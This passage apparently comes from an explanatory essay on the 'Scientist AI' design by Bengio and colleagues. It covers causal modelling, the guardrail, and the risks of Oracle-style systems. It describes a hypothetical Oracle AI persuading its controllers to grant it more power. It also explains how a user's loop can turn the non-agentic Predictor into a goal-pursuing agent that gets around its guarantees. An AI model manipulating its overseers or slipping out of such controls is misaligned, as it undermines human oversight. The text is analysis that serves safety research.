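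This is correct when the system has only correlations, but a Scientist AI's data would also include reports of past experiments and the dates of events. The 2026 design also rules out causal models in which a cause comes after its effect. If these don't show which theory is right, a good sampler samples both theories in proportion to their posterior probabilities. Remaining uncertain is better than being confidently wrong, but a cautious guardrail would then block more harmless actions.

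A related worry is that an AI that chooses its own experiments will learn faster than one that doesn't, so developers who avoid agents will fall behind. Bengio and colleagues answer that people or ordinary code can search, run tools and carry out experiments, while the Predictor only supplies probabilities. They would let developers add new observations to the dataset for a later training run, but not use them as rewards in the current one. This seems workable for slow laboratory research, but it could be a handicap in fields where a system can run thousands of experiments a day and learn from each.

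### Agents built around the generator

Even a system that never acts can influence people through its answers. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) warns that a sufficiently skilled "Oracle", an AI that can do nothing but answer questions, might persuade its controllers to give it more power. One remedy the paper proposes is to let the Oracle choose only from a limited set of answers that people know or strongly suspect to be safe. The Predictor's output is fairly close to this, because a single probability leaves little room for persuasion, but a theory generator writes free text, which leaves much more.

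A user can also supply the goal by repeatedly asking which action would most probably achieve it, carrying out the answer and reporting the result. The Predictor keeps no memory between questions, but the user's program can include the whole history in each new question. The combined system would then pursue a goal even though no part of the sampler does. Asking how to cure a disease could also produce a plan that involves building an agent.

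The guardrail is supposed to catch such plans by estimating the harm from releasing each answer, which requires theories about how people might use the answer. Bengio and colleagues say their guarantees don't cover deliberate misuse or agents built on top of the Predictor. LawZero says it is now researching such agents.
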